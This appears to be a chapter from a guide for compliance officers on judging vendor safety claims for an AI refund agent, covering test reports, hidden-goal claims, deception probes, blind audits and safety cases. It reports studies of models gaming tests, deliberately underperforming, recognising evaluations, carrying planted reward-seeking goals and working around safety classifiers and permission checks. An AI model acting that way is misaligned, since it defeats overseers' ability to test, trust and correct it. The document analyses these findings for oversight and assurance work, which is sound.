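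Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked an Astra model to play chess as a test of "your ability", and it used a chess engine in 20 of 20 runs. After Hoang added a definition of ability that ruled out such help, it used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs without engine use leave an upper bound of 45% on the rate of use, still far below the original 20 out of 20. Hoang questions whether the original behaviour was cheating, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

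The officer can't multiply 4.1% by 40,000 conversations and expect 1,640 cases of cheating a month, because Gray Swan tested the model on other tasks and outside the retailer's deployment. The benchmark counts only cheating, and an agent that never cheats can still make honest mistakes, such as misquoting a return deadline. The ranking can help the retailer decide which agents to test, but the retailer still needs to test the one it buys.

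### What a usable test report must state

Test reports have no settled format. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft on testing language models and agents, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a broader draft, AI 200-2, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. This draft sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. NIST specifically invited procurement specialists to comment on it, with a deadline of 6 October. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) stresses that the draft is flexible. Because of that flexibility, the retailer has to decide for itself what to ask for.

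The draft also contains a warning, which Zhao quotes, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". A retailer that starts from its own objectives is more likely to notice when a vendor has measured something else. The following list applies that approach to the refund agent, drawing on Huang's format for recording evidence and Zhao's advice on evaluation claims. A usable report states:

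- The question: which decision the test should inform, and which of the retailer's rules it covers.
- The deployment: the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters, with the dates of the test.
- The cases: where they came from, how many are distinct, how many times each one ran, and how closely the mix matches the retailer's customers.
- The definition of failure: what counted as a failure, with an example, and which records the grader could see.
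- The grader: who or what it was, how many planted failures it caught, and how many good runs it flagged.
- The counts: runs and failures for each type of request, with upper bounds and the score of a trivial baseline.
- The attacks: whether attackers could change their approach after a refusal, and how many tries they had.
- The history: when the vendor fixed the number of runs, which runs it excluded, and the results of any earlier tests.
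- The gaps: which rules never came up, and which harms nobody tested for.
- The tester: who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the retailer or an auditor can repeat it.

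## Claims about hidden goals, deception and intent

Even a test report with every item on that list might not support the brochure's statement that the agent "has no hidden goals". Suppose training rewarded the model for closing conversations quickly, and it learned to give whatever answer ends them soonest. If it also learned to answer carefully when a conversation looks like a test, it would pass the vendor's tests and then mislead customers.

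Part of a claim about deception is easier to check. If the agent tells a customer that an order doesn't qualify for a refund, the officer can compare the reply with the refund policy and the order database, and look up whether the agent had read the order. These records can show that the reply was false and that the agent had the right information, but not whether it made a mistake or misled the customer on purpose. Investigators face the same question about motive after larger incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

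### Why good behaviour can't prove the absence of a hidden goal

More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, for a reason that Seth and Sankarapu set out in May 2026. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A behavioural test records what the model writes and does during the test.
2. A model with a hidden goal may behave during the test exactly as a model without one would.
3. If it does, the two models leave the same record.
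4. A record that fits both models equally well can't show which of them the tester had.
5. So a clean record can't establish that a model has no hidden goal, however long the record is.

The same reasoning applied to the agent's own log, which looks complete whether or not the agent left out a refund.

Most of the argument is hard to dispute, but it is unclear how likely a model is to behave perfectly throughout a test while having another goal. This is much easier for a model that can tell tests from real work, because it can hide its goal whenever it is being tested. A model that can't tell them apart could still do it if its goal affects only situations the test leaves out.

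Bad test results still count as evidence, and a clean result can make a hidden goal less likely, provided some models with hidden goals would have failed the test.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. "No hidden goals" is fragile even when an honest laboratory has tested carefully, because evidence about behaviour is the wrong kind to support a claim about goals.

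### Twenty-one governance instruments

Governments have begun to ask for assurances that have this problem. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes. For each one, they estimated how much access to a model its accepted evidence assumes and how much outside evaluators can get. They used the scale from outputs to full internals, with an added top level for state inspection. They defined available access as the highest level that four organisations routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing groups METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

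| Rating | What it means | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Outsiders can routinely check some claims and partly check others | 1: Singapore's AI Verify and its accompanying framework |
| Amber | Outsiders could check the claims in part, under special access arrangements | 16, including Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (on the most powerful general-purpose models) and South Korea's AI Basic Act |
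| Red | Checking needs access that outside evaluators don't have at scale | 3: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it |
| No rating | | 1: a UN General Assembly resolution |

No instrument was rated green throughout. Singapore's did best because its tests cover properties that can be verified from outputs, such as measured bias and robustness to specified inputs.

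The overall pattern is believable, but the individual ratings deserve less weight. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on summaries for the rest. They report four red ratings, but their table has three. They assign SB 53 and Article 55 the same level of access, outputs plus documents, yet rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. They justify the red rating by saying that outputs and documents can't verify claims about catastrophic risk, but that would apply to Article 55 too. They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it does.

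Whether these laws require proof about a model's goals is also debatable. Seth and Sankarapu infer that the risk report required by SB 53 is meaningful only if the developer can establish properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. They concede that many instruments may be designed to have firms follow a procedure instead of proving a result. If the refund agent's vendor writes that its laboratory "complies with SB 53", the officer should therefore treat this as a claim about process, which gives no assurance about the model's goals.

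### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its newest model often notices when it is being tested, which makes the argument more worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes its key figure from an automated audit of behaviour in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice.

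Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The refund agent runs on Fable 5.2, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model may have become slightly more careful, or it may have avoided doing something seriously wrong. Without that information, an officer can't tell how far to discount the audit's good results.

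Other developers' models also recognise tests, and the scores depend heavily on the method. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a different comparison, in which Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest of any model. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that awareness has fallen since then.

Some of this awareness develops during training unrelated to safety tests. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of its o3 model during a stage of training that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

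Later training made the results harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of runs with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% late in capabilities training to 0.7% at release, and the share in which the model wrote about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave thoughts about grading or oversight out of its written reasoning. OpenAI could not yet tell which, so a real model's record fitted two explanations, much as Seth and Sankarapu describe.

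Behavioural tests still found problems. In another test, the model learned that a high score would have consequences such as losing capabilities. The share of runs in which it took misaligned actions, such as deliberately underperforming, rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

Apollo Research found a related kind of reasoning in October 2026, described in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reading transcripts from standard tests, the researchers noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might change it through later training. Nobody had prompted this, and the test scenarios did not mention training. For example, GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future.

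In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developer's own. A model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep that goal. Højmark and Newman therefore want evaluators to study models throughout training as well as at the end. They suspect that GLM-5.3's habit of reasoning this way grew out of reasoning about rewards and grading, but this is a guess. Their examples show that a current model can reason this way, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 has a hidden goal.

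Much of what evaluators know about hidden goals, deception and intent comes from reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

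### Probes and the base rate

A model's internal activity might differ between honest and deceptive responses even when the outputs look the same. The simplest tool for detecting this is a linear probe, a small classifier applied to the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive responses and record these numbers for each. They then find a weight for every number so that the weighted sum tends to be high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. The probe flags a new response if its sum exceeds a chosen threshold.

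In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried such probes on a Llama model in scenarios that included concealing insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Goldowsky-Dill's team measured false alarms on ordinary chats unrelated to deception.

An officer might conclude that an alarm is at least 95% likely to be right. But that depends on the base rate, which is how common deception is in the first place. If p is the share of responses that are deceptive, d the share of those that the probe catches, and f the false alarm rate on honest responses, then

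share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

The table applies this to 40,000 replies a month, with d at 99% and f at 1%.

| Deceptive replies | Number in a month | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 | 396 | 396 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | about 40 | 400 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | about 4 | 400 | 99% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100% |

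If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the probe's alarms are false. The probe is still useful, because staff can check about 400 flagged replies against the order database instead of all 40,000. At two minutes per flagged reply, this takes about 13 hours.

A compliance officer can't verify that the agent is honest by counting alarms. An honest agent would set off 400 alarms a month on average, and four deceptive replies would raise that to 404, but chance alone would often move the monthly count by 20 in either direction.

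Nobody knows the right base rate for a refund agent. In a sample of its staff's recent conversations with its coding agent, OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in about one in 10,000. That reasoning isn't deception, but the figure shows how rare the behaviour monitors look for can be in ordinary use.

The detection rate may not carry over either. The researchers could calculate it only because they knew which responses were deceptive, and other kinds of deception may look different inside another model. OpenAI also warns that training a model against a probe may teach it to avoid detection. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that such methods can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

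The retailer can't run a probe on Fable 5.2 anyway, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which an independent verifier would repeat a laboratory's internal tests inside a secure computing environment to keep the weights secret. Besides running a probe, the verifier would use activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from another input to see whether its behaviour changes. The verifier would also compare the model before and after safety training, and would publish the outcome even if the tests failed.

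This plan's pilot covers only claims that a verifier can test on a set of examples, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. A general claim that the model has no hidden objective would be out of scope. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching tests are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of tests on the largest ones.

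Seth and Sankarapu would require a probe to score at least 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A probe could reach 0.95 and still have a false alarm rate far above 1%, so a buyer would also need to know the false alarm rate.

### Blind audits of planted goals

A probe needs examples of what it should find, but someone auditing a model for hidden goals may not know what those goals are. Researchers have therefore planted goals in models and asked other people to find them.

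In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, taught a model about supposed flaws in the automated scoring that laboratories use in training, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that the scoring favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also exploited flaws it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores.

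Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal using a mixture of interpretability, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the goal.

This is encouraging evidence that a skilled team with deep access can find a hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu emphasise the advantage of the teams with interpretability tools, but those teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed. The exercise used only one model, which did have a planted goal, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported a hidden goal in a model without one. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training might also leave fewer traces in the data than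 one that researchers plant.

A later Anthropic exercise, cited by Seth and Sankarapu, found that an audit before release can catch a model that sabotages overtly. Such an audit is less informative about a model that acts on a hidden goal rarely and carefully.

The retailer's access to Fable 5.2 is similar to that of the team that failed. Anthropic has far better access, and it already runs monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could help within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

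### Whether many weak signals add up

Some people accept that no single test can rule out a hidden goal but think that many kinds of evidence together can justify confidence. Behavioural tests, monitors and internal probes that find nothing wrong would each make a hidden goal less likely, as would months of uneventful use. Safety cases that argue a model is trustworthy rely on combining such evidence. Supporters point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators also accept evidence that falls short of proof.

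Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know much more about how aircraft and medical devices fail than about how AI agents fail, and that physics or chemistry limits what those products can do. Yet their pilot relies on agreement between several imperfect tests, so they accept the principle and disagree about whether the tests share a weakness.

Suppose, for illustration, that the officer initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model with one would pass any single test half the time. If ten tests are independent, such a model has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing them all. Ten clean results would then lower the officer's estimate from 10% to about 0.01%.

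If there is a 40% chance that a model with a hidden goal would recognise all ten as tests and behave well throughout, the same ten clean results lower the suspicion only to about 4%. A hundred more tests of that kind would barely change it. In the extreme case Seth and Sankarapu describe, such a model always hides its goal, so the suspicion stays at 10%.

Several signals can justify more confidence than one if they fail for different reasons. Ten benchmarks add little more evidence than one if the model recognises them all equally easily as tests. Reading a model's internal activity adds evidence to behavioural tests because a model that controls its replies may not control everything inside it. Observing real use also adds evidence because the model may see fewer signs that it is being tested.

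Laboratories have several kinds of evidence, but outsiders can't see how they combine it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It is a good sign that the estimate changed, but Anthropic did not publish a formula that would let anyone else reach the same answer. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers data for its risk verdicts and then decides by "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good. The officer can record the rating as Anthropic's opinion.

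### Claims the officer can check instead

The officer can replace "no hidden goals" with narrower claims that are supported by records. The first claim in the table is the one rewritten earlier, about the laboratory's own tests, and the others are for the refund agent.

| Substitute claim | How the officer can check it | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, the laboratory ran a named test for hidden objectives on this model version, with no positive results | Match the version and date in the system card, then ask for the test report | Whether the model recognised the test; goals that the test does not cover |
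| An outside group examined the model's internal activity as well as its outputs | Read the group's own report for the version, access and time it had | What the group missed |
| The laboratory's monitors found no strategic deception in a stated period | Find the published statement, then ask how many conversations the monitors covered and how many planted cases they caught | Deception that the monitors can't detect; behaviour in the retailer's deployment |
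| In a random sample of 500 March replies, none contradicted the order record that the agent had just read | Compare the replies with the order database and the log of its lookups | Why the agent behaves as it does; misleading omissions; a rate below about 0.6% |
| The agent broke the refund policy no more often with unannounced test customers than with announced ones | Send the same requests both ways and count the breaches | Whether the model also recognised the unannounced tests |
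| The payment system rejects any refund above $200 without staff approval | Test the limit and confirm that every refund passes through it | The model's goals; harm from smaller refunds or bad advice |

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The retailer holds the records for the last three. For the laboratory's tests and monitors, the retailer usually depends on what the laboratory publishes, and an outside audit removes only part of that dependence. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI laboratories. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the laboratory, and the top two are not yet feasible.

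Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company "did not find any instances" of long-horizon strategic deception. It also reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Together with some very rare cases, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Both claims describe what the monitors found in one setting. If a vendor shortens them to "the model does not deceive", it replaces a claim about observed events with one about the model's hidden properties, and the officer should restore the original wording.

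Comparing announced and unannounced test customers is worth the effort because it directly tests whether the agent behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. If the agent breaks the policy in 1% of announced tests and 5% of unannounced ones, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the vendor's results are probably too optimistic. If the two rates match, the officer has modest evidence that announcing a test makes little difference.

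The payment limit protects the retailer's money better than any of the evidence about the model's goals, because it applies regardless of why the model requests a refund.

The officer should also record when each finding stops applying, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. If the model changes, the findings about the laboratory's tests and the outside group's examination no longer apply, but the finding about the payment limit still does.

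## Reading a safety case

The payment limit, the March sample and the laboratory's tests each support a narrow claim, but the retailer has to decide whether to launch the agent. A safety case connects such findings to that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A vendor may give the officer one for its agent, and some laboratories publish similar documents about their models. An officer who can't judge all the evidence can still check whether the argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

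### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is the conclusion, such as "the refund agent is safe enough to handle refund requests until 30 June". Sub-claims divide it into smaller statements, and evidence such as settings, logs and test results supports each one. The argument explains why the evidence would make the claim true. For example, a refused test request supports a claim about all refunds only if every refund goes through the payment system.

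An assumption is a claim the safety case relies on without proving it, for instance that customers in June will ask much the same questions as customers in March. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as an old key that lets the agent pay refunds by another route.

Authors often draw the case as a diagram, using one of two notations. Goal structuring notation is a flow chart with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the reasoning that divides a claim into sub-claims, and circles for evidence. Claims-arguments-evidence notation places the argument between the claim and the evidence. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the argument as a rule that connects the two.

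The argument is the first thing to look for, because authors sometimes leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case template whose diagram attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader of such a diagram can see which tests the developer ran but not why passing them would rule out an attack.

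### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, regulations passed in 1992 required offshore operators to produce safety cases too. Similar regulations for the railways came in 1994. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its installation meets it. That suits AI, which has few settled technical rules, but it lets the company choose which argument to make.

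Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They described four types of argument:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. Testers give the model stand-in tasks and train it to do them. If it still fails, they infer that it couldn't do the harmful task either.
- Control: the system might be able to cause the harm, but measures around it prevent this.
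- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts vouch for the system.

The $200 limit is part of a control argument, because the same model could pay out $300 through an account without the limit. A claim that the agent quotes the return deadline correctly needs a trustworthiness argument, because nothing in the payment system stops the agent from misquoting the deadline.

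Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these types in the order listed as AI became more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early cases would rely on inability arguments, and warned that the other types lacked well-established methods. The officer can also use the type to judge when an argument might stop being valid. An inability argument can fail when the vendor moves to a stronger model, and a control argument can fail when somebody changes the settings. A trustworthiness argument can fail when customers make requests unlike those in the tests.

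### The 2026 taxonomy

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and published a broader classification in January 2026. They sort claims into three groups: claims that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system; claims that it is safe within stated limits; and claims that it is safe because it lacks certain abilities. The table applies their six kinds of argument to the refund agent.

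| Kind of argument | What a vendor might write | What the officer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | "The instructions, the payment limit and staff approval together prevent forbidden refunds." | Could one fault defeat several of these safeguards? |
| Comparative | "It makes no more mistakes than your staff." | How many mistakes do the staff make, and who counted? |
| Risk-based | "Expected losses are below your limit." | Where does the estimate come from, and who set the limit? |
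| Causal | "It misquoted deadlines because of an outdated file, which we have replaced." | Did the mistakes stop after the replacement? |
| Capability-oriented | "It cannot issue a large refund without approval." | Does the limit cover every route to a payment? |
| Normative | "We follow a recognised safety framework." | Why would following it make this agent safe? |

The last kind needs particular care. One of Lee and colleagues' examples relies on the premise that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". Anyone who accepts that premise has already accepted the conclusion for every system the framework covers, so the premise needs its own evidence.

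Evidence falls into seven types: tests and user studies, comparisons with a baseline, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, records of real use, and analysis of a model's internal workings. The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues intend them to describe a case rather than grade it. Their list of common weaknesses is more useful for judging quality. Many cases don't define what counts as safe enough, or state the age, coverage and independence of their evidence. At most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after launch.

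### A safety case for the refund agent

Clymer and colleagues begin by defining the system and the decision, then list the outcomes to rule out. Here the system is the deployment as documented on 1 April, and the decision is whether to run it until 30 June. The retailer wants to rule out losing $10,000 a month to forbidden refunds, meaning unapproved refunds that its policy prohibits, and misleading customers in 1% or more of replies.

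| Part | Content | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Until 30 June, forbidden refunds will cost less than $10,000 a month, and fewer than 1% of replies will mislead a customer | Specialist for the refunds; nobody yet for the replies |
| Sub-claim 1 | The agent cannot refund more than $200 on an order without staff approval | Officer |
| Evidence for 1 | The payment system's rule, the log of test requests, and the list of accounts and keys that can issue refunds | Officer, with the payment team |
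| Sub-claim 2 | Software will pause the agent before forbidden refunds reach $10,000 in a month | Specialist |
| Evidence for 2 | The log of hourly checks, and a test of the pause | Officer |
| Further evidence for 2 | A test of how many forbidden refunds attackers can obtain in an hour | Specialist |
| Sub-claim 3 | Fewer than 1% of replies will mislead a customer | Nobody yet |
| Evidence for 3 | A random sample of March replies, the reviewers' score sheets, and the number of planted mistakes they caught | Auditor |
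| Assumption for 3 | The model will treat customers after launch as it did in March | Nobody yet |

A claim is at least as hard to check as anything it depends on, so two entries in the top claim's row are harder to check than most of the evidence below it.

Sub-claim 1 alone would not protect the retailer. If all 40,000 conversations in a month ended in a forbidden $200 refund, the loss would be $8 million. Under sub-claim 2, software compares refunds with the policy every hour and pauses the agent once the month's forbidden refunds reach $5,000. The total then stays below $10,000 unless the agent issues more than 25 forbidden refunds of $200 within an hour. The agent averages about 55 conversations an hour, so nearly half would have to end in such a refund.

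The obvious defeater is a trick message that hundreds of people use in one evening. The officer would need a specialist to estimate how likely this is. But if the payment system allowed the agent only 25 refunds an hour, the officer could check that limit without a specialist. The limit would make some genuine customers wait for their money at busy times.

Sub-claim 3 has weaker support. The March sample did not establish a rate below 1% even for March. A larger sample might fix that, but nobody can show in advance that the model will keep behaving the same way, partly because nobody can rule out a hidden goal. An auditor could sample April's replies after April ends. The retailer could therefore launch based on the refund limits and test the claim about replies every month.

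### Why support does not simply add up

Safety cases sometimes contain two arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough. Suppose each has a 90% chance of being sound. If their errors are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the only flaw either could have is one they share, the chance that both fail is still 10%.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. Let c be the chance of a shared flaw that defeats both arguments, and suppose that their other errors are independent. Each argument still fails 10% of the time overall, so

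P(both fail) = c + (0.1 − c)² / (1 − c)

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that both arguments fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw nearly doubles the doubt. The refund agent and the hourly check, for example, both get delivery dates from the order database. If a date is wrong, the agent may pay a forbidden refund and the check will pass it. Adding a check that uses the courier's records would help more than adding another that uses the same database.

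An auditor can sometimes measure the overlap. Huang trained a warning monitor on a benchmark's verdicts, and it flagged 161 of the runs that the benchmark marked as failures. If the monitor's flags had been independent of the benchmark's verdicts, the expected number would have been 93.

The arithmetic is different when a top claim needs all of its sub-claims. If the refund agent's three sub-claims each have a 90% chance of being true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. Each sub-claim can therefore look solid while there is still about a 27% chance that at least one is false, which would leave the top claim unsupported.

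These percentages are invented, and for most real arguments nobody could measure them. The calculation is a reason to look for shared flaws, but it can't turn a safety case into a reliable probability.

### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is one of the most complete public arguments of this kind. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2, so the officer can't use it alone to support a claim about the refund agent's model.

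In the section on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims that combine several of the 2024 types. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to an inability argument. Others are that harm from misalignment would probably be mitigated (control) and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (trustworthiness). Anthropic also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, a small step towards deference.

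The claim about unknown misalignment shows why it matters whether lines of evidence depend on each other. It has four sub-claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training these models received, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, yet concludes overall that it is "very unlikely". That can be reasonable if the four lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both the alignment assessment and the evidence from earlier models.

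Evidence can also become outdated or prove incomplete. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for security, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had also become too easy to measure further progress.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and has sometimes accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) saw the report and additional non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing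 and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

The reviewers of the August report had different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the result by saying that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

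For the section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

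Public readers can't fully check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

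Evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. None of this is about refunds, but the officer can use the same approach on a vendor's safety case by asking a reviewer separate questions about the conclusion and the argument for it.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

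A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, published in 2009, criticised the aircraft's safety case as a paperwork exercise. An organisation that writes a safety case to satisfy a requirement may put its effort into the document and leave the hazards unchanged.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made the related objection that people who set out to argue that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. A vendor has the added incentive of a sale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly criticized safety cases for AI, saying that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

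Feakins and colleagues accept that badly made safety cases become "paper safety". But they say a proper case begins with a search for hazards, before the system exists, and its authors keep updating it until the system retires. Evidence collected during this work can change the design. They object that AI developers have mostly borrowed the final document and skipped this process. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash during tests. If AI developers leave out the methods used in aviation and nuclear power, the record of those industries is no longer a reason to trust AI safety cases.

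This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't show that a company under commercial pressure will follow the method. The retailer also can't supervise how a laboratory designs a model, but it can apply the advice to its own deployment. Before the pilot, it can list the harms it fears, and it can then record what it changed in response to each.

A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to have somebody argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues recommend reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, as if the AI system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to be cautious about formally requiring a risk case, but a weaker reason against asking a colleague with no stake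 in the purchase to spend a day writing down how the refund agent could lose money.

### Questions for any safety case

The officer can put the following questions to a vendor without knowing any machine learning:

- Which deployment, use and period does the top claim cover?
- How safe is safe enough, who decided that, and did they decide before seeing the results?
- Why would each piece of evidence make its claim true?
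- Which assumptions would ruin the case if they were false, and who will check them after launch?
- What is the most serious defeater anyone has found, and what did you change because of it?
- Which arguments rely on the same data, tests, people or model?
- Who looked for evidence against the claim, and would they have lost anything by finding it?
- What did outside reviewers see, what could you remove from their report, and did they accept the argument or only the conclusion?
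- Who has accepted the risk that remains?
- What event would make you withdraw the case, and when did you last revise it?

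## What certificates and independent audits establish

Suppose the refund agent's vendor answers some of those questions by sending a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate, and mentions that outside evaluators have audited the laboratory. Each involves an outside assessor, but all except AIUC-1 are about the companies behind the agent rather than the agent itself.

### What each document covers

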